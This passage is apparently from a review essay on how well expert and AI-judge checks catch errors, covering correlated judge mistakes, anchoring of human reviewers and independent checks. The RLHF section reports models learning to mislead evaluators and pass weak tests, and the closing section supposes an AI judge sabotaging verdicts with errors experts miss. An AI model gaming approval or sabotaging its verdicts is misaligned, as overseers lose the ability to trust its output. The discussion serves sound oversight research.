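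Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so shared difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Nine AI judges also favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All of these models date from early 2025 or before.

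Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what such overlap does to a panel. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference standard was the majority view of 100 people on each item. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

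effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

If these judges' errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual majority vote was right 72% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge. Choosing one judge from each family did not help, and the two most similar judges came from different companies, Anthropic and Google.

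Kohli's counts also show that all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and the published figures imply that they all chose the same wrong label on 29 of these. If each judge had picked one of the two wrong labels at random, all nine would have agreed on about one such item in 256. Because of these shared errors, 9.1% of the panel's unanimous verdicts were wrong. Difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset and at most about a third on the others.

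Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings that the models share, since at least 80% of people agreed on only 179 of the items. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine judges were worth only 2.0 independent votes even on RewardBench, which has fixed correct labels for which of two answers is better.

Kohli estimates that human panels are about twice as independent as AI panels, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. The method favours people in two ways. It simulates human panels by drawing labels at random from the pool for each item, which removes any habits that particular annotators share across items. It also uses the human majority as the reference standard.

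Correlated judges can still be useful if someone acts on each complaint instead of taking a vote. In Litvak's psychology papers, all the systems together caught 93 of the planted errors, and the best single system caught 71.

### People and models on the same items

The best data on how much the errors of people and models overlap come from medical diagnosis. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 40,762 diagnoses by physicians on 2,133 written cases. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, diagnosed the same cases. The case writers had set the correct diagnoses beforehand, and a panel of medical professionals had checked them. A physician or model missed a case if their list of up to five diagnoses did not include the correct one.

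The paper does not report ρ, but its percentages are enough to estimate it. The best model missed 34% of the cases.

| | Missed by physicians | Of these, also missed by the best model | Missed by both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One physician | 49% | 49% | 24% | 17% |
| Five physicians combined | 22% | 68% | 15% | 7% |

This gives a ρ of about 0.3 for one physician and 0.4 for five. Adding the model to a single physician halved the misses, though independent errors would have reduced them further. The model helped less with the cases that five physicians missed, where it missed twice as often as usual.

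Most of this overlap seems to come from cases that are hard for both. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they named the same wrong diagnosis less often than two models did, so combining a physician with a model worked better than the overlap between models would suggest.

These figures are a limited guide to AI judges. The researchers asked the models for five diagnoses, while physicians could stop after one, so the physicians' miss rate is probably too high. The models are now old, and the trend Goel's group found among models may or may not extend to the overlap between models' errors and people's. The task also differs from marking, because a physician who diagnoses a case from scratch doesn't first read a fluent wrong answer, which is one likely cause of shared error.

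A newer study is too small to add much. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, gave 40 cases to 42 orthopaedic physicians and to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model got four wrong, and the published counts imply that a majority of the 27 mid-career physicians also got each of those four wrong. But a majority of those physicians got each of 24 cases wrong, so the model's four errors would all fall among those 24 by chance about 12% of the time.

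*CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of riddles from 62 communities. Native speakers marked models' answers to riddles from their own culture, as did two AI judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When the judges disagreed about whether an answer was correct, two human markers also disagreed 27% of the time, 8.4 times as often as when the judges agreed. People and models evidently find many of the same answers hard to mark, so disagreement between judges is a useful sign that an answer needs another look.

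Using two judges does not help when both make the same mistake, and the two judges shared about two thirds of their errors. Both accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that a native speaker had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. Each judge also rejected at least a quarter of the answers that native speakers had accepted as valid alternatives to the official one. A native speaker would correct these mistakes, but the study uses native speakers' verdicts as its reference standard, so it cannot detect errors that they share with the judges.

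The same restriction applies to a more elaborate method in *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (Kelly, Boyd and colleagues, 2025). They consider a hospital that wants the majority opinion of five radiologists on every X-ray but can't afford to ask all five. Their method learns from earlier images how the radiologists' opinions correlate with one another and with an image classifier's predictions. For each new image, it predicts the missing votes, asks the radiologist whose vote would be most informative, and stops once the majority is clear enough. In tests on four sets of images, two of them medical, it needed fewer questions than the alternatives to predict the majority perfectly.

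This is a good way to save experts' time when their consensus is the goal, but it does not help find errors that the experts share.

### Counting the errors that both miss

There is almost no evidence on whether experts and models miss the same subtle errors when checking someone else's answer. *FindTheFlaws* and MEDEC tested both on the same material but published only separate miss rates. On the medical exam questions in *FindTheFlaws*, clinicians missed 56% of the flawed answers and o3-mini missed 22%. The share missed by both could be anywhere from zero to 22%, and would be 12% if their misses were independent. The overlap is easier to bound when both rates are very high. When a right verdict was reached by faulty reasoning, programmers failed to describe 74% of the flaws and o3-mini failed to describe 76%, so both must have failed on at least half of them.

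Amoei and colleagues propose that before adopting a model, each hospital count how often its clinicians and the model are wrong on the same cases. Clinicians would record their diagnosis and plan before seeing the model's answer, and a fixed version of the model would receive the same information. The hospital would then grade both against a standard chosen in advance and sort the cases into four groups: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the model wrong, and both wrong.

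In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The clinician's total error rate is 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%, so independent errors would coincide in 0.71% of cases. The observed rate is about twice that, although the correlation between the errors (ρ) is only 0.10. When errors are rare, even a weak correlation multiplies the number of cases that both get wrong. With a ρ of 0.3, as in Zöller's data, both would be wrong in 3.0% of cases, more than four times the independent rate.

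Because errors are rare, the audit also needs many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if joint errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent. In an audit of 1,000 cases, about seven joint errors would occur by chance, too few to estimate the rate precisely. By their calculation, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases and 60% of the time with 20,000. The limit is probably too strict to be practical, since few hospitals could check that many cases and some shared difficulty is likely in any field. In mammography, for example, they cite evidence that the lesions radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

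Amoei's group has not tested the proposal by measuring overlap in a working clinic, and it knows of no hospital that has published the four counts for unaided clinicians and a fixed model on its own cases. The overlap may also grow once clinicians and the model work together. In 58 cases from a trial the group cites, the model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses 3% of the time when it answered before the clinician and 48% when it answered after.

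## What this means for oversight

Suppose an organisation asks an expert and an AI judge to check 1,000 answers, of which 100 are flawed, and rejects every answer that either of them flags. To keep the example simple, neither raises any false alarms. The expert misses 40 of the flaws and the AI judge misses 30. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, about 23 flaws get past both of them.

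### Errors that pass both checks

The organisation rejects 77 answers and accepts 923, of which 23 (2.5%) are flawed. If it sends the accepted answers to the same pair again, they will report no flaws, because both of them miss the ones that remain. It will record that 7.7% of the 1,000 answers were flawed and that it removed them all, when in fact 10% were flawed.

A standard way to estimate how many flaws two readers have both missed, borrowed from counting wild animals, doesn't help here because it assumes that they miss flaws independently. The model found 53 of the 60 flaws the expert found, which suggests it catches 88% of all flaws. It found 70 in total, so the method estimates that there are about 79. Together the two found 77, so they should have missed only two. But the more they tend to miss the same flaws, the more this method underestimates how many they both missed.

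A real second pass would probably catch some missed errors, because some misses are only lapses of attention. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators reviewed their own error marks and marked additional errors equal to 30% to 41% of their original count. But a second look is unlikely to help if the reader missed a flaw because of a false belief or a gap in knowledge.

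### Training on approval

The hidden flaws matter more if a developer uses the pair's approval to train the model that writes the answers, because training then rewards the 23 hidden flaws as much as correct work. If training removes nine tenths of the flaws that the pair can see and none of the others, the next 1,000 answers will contain about 31 flaws, 23 of them hidden. The model has improved a lot, but the pair now misses three quarters of its flaws instead of a quarter, even though neither the expert nor the judge has changed. A detection rate measured on the old model's answers would be far too high for the new model. Hidden flaws could even become more common if whatever hides them, such as a confident explanation, also wins approval.

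*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a model's errors harder for people to catch. This method trains a model to produce answers that people approve of, usually using a program that imitates their ratings. The researchers trained small models on reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. The answers became hardly any more accurate, but evaluators approved more of them. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming. The evaluators were freelancers and students, who had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

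A later article on ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the training setup. The code cut the stories so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the model could not have worked out the right answer. The program that supplied the rewards did not receive the story. When the critics used a newer model and gave the full story to both the model and the reward program, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the text again, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as it had in the original setup. They corrected only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. Wen's group told them that limited information was a deliberate and realistic part of the design.

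The 2024 figures are therefore poor evidence of how far ordinary training misleads people, though the critics accept that the general risk is real. Their corrected run suggests that training mostly rewards correct answers when the writer can find them and the judge can partly check them. This is encouraging for the 77 flaws the pair can see, but less so for the other 23, because the judge doesn't notice them and so can't reward a writer for avoiding them.

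A supervisor may also train a model better if the two make different mistakes. In 12 pairs of models, Goel and colleagues trained the stronger model on labels from the weaker one. The stronger model gained more on tasks where its mistakes differed more from its supervisor's.

### People checking a model that is usually right

In the example, the expert and the judge work separately, but in practice a reviewer often sees the model's answer first and knows that the model is usually right. Recchia and colleagues tested this in two studies of people without specialist knowledge (*Confirmation bias*, July 2025). The questions came from law, medicine and Lojban, and each had two possible answers.

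In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, first alone and then after talking to GPT-3.5. They knew the model was usually but not always right, and they could not look anything up. They spent a median of about seven minutes on each question. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation.

In the second study, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to look up, written by the same model. A separate group of ten did the research without seeing an AI answer.

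| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| **Study 1:** model alone | 75% |
| People after talking to the model | 69% |
| People who also read arguments for both sides | 73% |
| **Study 2:** model alone | 75% |
| People who saw its answer and did research | 74% |
| People who also had a list of points to look up | 73% |
| People who did research without AI (10 people) | 73% |

Accepting every answer from the model would have been free and at least as accurate as any of these checks. The checks in the second study cost $17.50 per question.

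In the first study, the model was wrong on one of each person's four questions, or 192 times in all, and people still reached the right answer in 72 of those cases. But the overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also got the wrong answer in about 100 of the 576 cases where the model was right. In 40 of the 72 successes, they had noticed contradictions in the model's replies, pieced together the answer from information in them, or both. In another 20, the model had switched to supporting the right answer. Looking for contradictions would work much less well against a model that stays consistent when it is wrong.

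Reading arguments for both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but the overall gain over conversation alone was not statistically significant. The lists of points to look up did not help either. Specialists judged that only about 40% of the points were likely to help a non-expert.

In the second study, doing research raised people's confidence even in wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any one of the model's claims may have strengthened people's belief in its conclusion. The spread of scores also suggests that people deferred to the model. The standard deviation was 4 to 6 points among people who saw the model's answer and 12 among those who did not. The two best researchers without AI scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw its answers, and the two worst scored 50% and 58%. Only ten people worked without AI, too few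 for firm conclusions, but seeing the answer may have lowered the scores of the best checkers and raised those of the worst.

These results contrast with a well-known 2022 experiment by Bowman and others, in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a correct answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. The difference was larger in a repeat of the experiment. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered when they already knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy would do better than either one alone, but it depends on people knowing things that the model does not, and this advantage shrinks as models learn more.

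The evidence for this is indirect. Hard questions could produce both long conversations and wrong answers, whatever strategy people used. The pattern also appeared only on the factual questions, although people working with the model had beaten it on reading comprehension too. Neither of the 2025 studies tested subject experts, who have more knowledge of their own to compare the model's answer with.

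### Deferring to the better judge

If accepting the model's answer gives better results than checking it, one option is to defer to whichever judge is better. Choosing one judge for a whole set of questions requires a fair test of both against known answers. Picking the better judge for each question could work much better, but someone has to know which one to trust each time.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy could be gained by choosing between human and AI judgments. They had 416 crowd workers judge 3,957 items, such as factual answers, possible lies by a model and unsafe plans by AI agents. The majority view of three workers was right 62.5% of the time, and a Claude Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of the items, the majority was right and the model was wrong, so a method that always picked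 the right source would reach 78.0%. Both were wrong on the remaining 22%, where choosing between them could not help.

The researchers then tried to build such a referee from the confidence of the workers and the models. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–model pairing. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination with hindsight, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than using the better source for everything. The confidence scores didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer from the Sonnet model, the right one has the higher confidence score only 73% of the time.

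Deferring to people worked better in a narrower task. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built a fact-checking model at Google DeepMind and ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences. Its confidence was the share of runs that gave the same verdict. The model was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority view of crowd workers 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, the workers were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Sending those sentences to people raised the overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same data, so the gain is probably a little inflated.

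The method also does not catch the most worrying errors, which are those the model makes with high confidence. By these figures, the model was wrong about 236 times, and about 125 of those errors were in high-confidence sentences that no person saw. Low confidence is a good reason to ask an expert, but an organisation that uses this method should also have people check a random sample of the high-confidence cases.

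### Assistance and anchoring

Another response is to help people find errors without telling them what to conclude. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help on the sentences the model was unsure about. Showing people the model's verdict and reasoning helped when the model was right, but made them less accurate than unaided workers when it was wrong. Showing only the model's search results and quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model was right and did not lower it when the model was wrong. With this kind of help, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

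The benefit faded as the workers gained experience. Their unaided accuracy over all the sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult ones. Showing everything, including the model's confidence, now made their judgments worse. Subject experts may not gain from such help either, though the study did not test any.

Newer results from Shi and colleagues are more discouraging. Some workers saw the model's top three answers in random order, each with a short justification. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but their accuracy on items the model got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The share of items that both the workers and the model got wrong therefore rose from 22% to about 28%. A manager who looked only at the workers' overall accuracy would have missed that they had become much less useful as a check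 on the model. A second method, in which a model divided the task into parts and filled in most of them, had a similar effect. The comparisons were not randomised, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the drop.

Professional translators seem to resist this better. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) gave translators passages in which a system based on GPT-4 had already marked possible errors. The translators could remove, change or add marks. They ended up with an average of 1.6 marked errors per passage, compared with 0.5 without help, and spent 31 seconds per error instead of 71.

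The second figure overstates the method's benefit, because the time per passage fell only from 58 to 52 seconds. The rest of the gain comes from the larger number of errors marked, and most of those came from the model, which had marked 1.5 per passage by itself. It is hard to tell whether the extra marks are real errors. Translators who started from the same marks also agreed with one another more, but they would have done so even if the marks were wrong.

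A better test is whether people still look for errors the AI has not marked. Zouhar and colleagues put nonsense phrases into some translations and made sure the AI marks did not cover them. Translators with AI help marked the nonsense 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those without. So the marks did not stop them from reading the unmarked text, although their overall scores for the passages reflected the damage less reliably.

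Riley and colleagues tested the opposite risk, that people will accept marks that are wrong. They labelled random words as major errors and mixed these fake marks with genuine ones. Translators left 12.8% of the fake marks unchanged in Chinese-to-English work and 24.8% in English-to-German, though one person left 78.8%. Most translators were therefore fairly careful, but an organisation that relied on one reviewer could end up with someone who accepts most fake marks. Planting a few is a simple way to check a reviewer for this.

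When given genuine AI marks, the translators deleted or changed about half and marked roughly two new errors for every one the AI had marked. The result matched twice-checked human work more closely than ordinary marking from scratch did, and it took 2% to 12% less time. The standard is still other translators' marks, so this comparison would not reveal any blind spot that translators share.

Translators may do better than the crowd workers partly because they are experts, but they also get a different kind of help. They see marked phrases, which they can check at once against the source text, while the crowd workers see a complete answer with a justification, which gives them a conclusion to agree with. The evidence supports giving experts help that points to something they can check, and asking for their own verdict before showing them the model's.

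### Checks that depend on neither

Some checks do not rely on anyone noticing the error. A faulty program fails a test, a biopsy can settle a diagnosis, and a forecast eventually turns out right or wrong. A verified reference answer can help in the same way.

A few independent checks can expose a problem that no amount of rereading would reveal. In the opening example, the expert and the AI judge could reread all 923 accepted answers and find nothing. If the organisation ran an independent check on 120 of them, chosen at random, it would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the flaws. Finding one would show that the expert and the AI judge shared a blind spot, and would give the organisation an example to learn from.

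These checks also have gaps. Outcomes can arrive too late to prevent harm, and they are usually available only for advice that someone followed. Tests cover only what their writers thought to include. In their programming experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. The trained model produced faulty programs that still passed the evaluators' own simple tests.

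Machine-checked proof is the strictest check. Suppose a model writes a long proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, along with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. The theorem would rule out any method of computing a matrix's permanent (the determinant formula with every minus sign changed to a plus) in which the number of additions and multiplications grows only as a fixed power of the matrix's size. Lean would reject the proof if it contained a slip like the reversed inequalities that olympiad markers overlook, however well the proof read.

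An expert would still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by VP ≠ VNP. If a definition accidentally allowed only positive numbers in the computation, subtraction would be impossible, and Lean would accept a correct proof of a much weaker theorem. To find such a mistake, the expert would only have to read the statement and its definitions, which are far shorter than the proof.

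Most of the work that experts and AI judges assess has no formal statement of what counts as good. Nobody can write down in Lean what makes a legal memo thorough or a reply to a distressed person helpful. A program can still check parts of such work, such as whether a quotation appears in the source or whether the figures in a table add up, which leaves experts more time for the rest.

### Whether experts can have the last word

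Jain and colleagues give three reasons for keeping people involved even if AI judges become more accurate. People may still notice things that models miss. Human answers are right by definition on questions about what people want. And a capable AI judge might sabotage its verdicts, a risk that institutions have much more experience managing in people.

There is also some direct evidence that human decisions improve the work of AI systems. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out social science studies. When the model did everything, 72% of the studies had a critical failure, such as a question that the data could not answer. The rate was 16% when fixed code handled the data and statistics and a person had to approve the question, the method and the final paper.

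The main comparison changed both the code and the human role, so it can't show how much the people contributed. A smaller follow-up of 80 studies suggests that each change helped on its own. The people could also refuse to approve a bad study, so part of the improvement may come from blocking bad studies rather than producing better ones. Even with these controls, 35% of the studies lacked a credible method for showing cause and effect.

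The case against treating expert judgement as final is that experts' verdicts are often unreliable, including when they find nothing wrong. Almaghout and colleagues compared which translated passages professionals had marked as free of errors. The F1 score between two professionals was only 0.10, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The passages were long and many of the disputed errors were minor, so the low score doesn't mean that the professionals missed serious mistakes. But an organisation that accepts an answer is relying on a verdict of "no errors found", and in this study that verdict depended heavily on who checked the passage.

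The argument from human values is also limited. People are the authority on what they want, but they can be wrong about whether a particular answer will give it to them. For example, a patient can decide how much risk to accept from a treatment, but both the patient and the doctor can be wrong about how large that risk is. The possibility of sabotage is a good reason not to leave the final decision to an AI judge, but an expert may not notice the sabotage, because a capable saboteur would choose errors that experts tend to miss.

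It therefore seems sensible to let experts decide what a question means, which risks are acceptable and whether a formal statement captures the intended claim. Where an independent check exists on a matter of fact, it should overrule both the expert and the AI judge. The hardest cases are factual questions that nobody can settle in time, such as whether a long report has left out an important study. For these, an organisation can run an audit like the one Amoei and colleagues propose for hospitals, using similar questions with known answers. It has to repeat the audit when the model changes, because training may have removed the errors the expert was good at finding.
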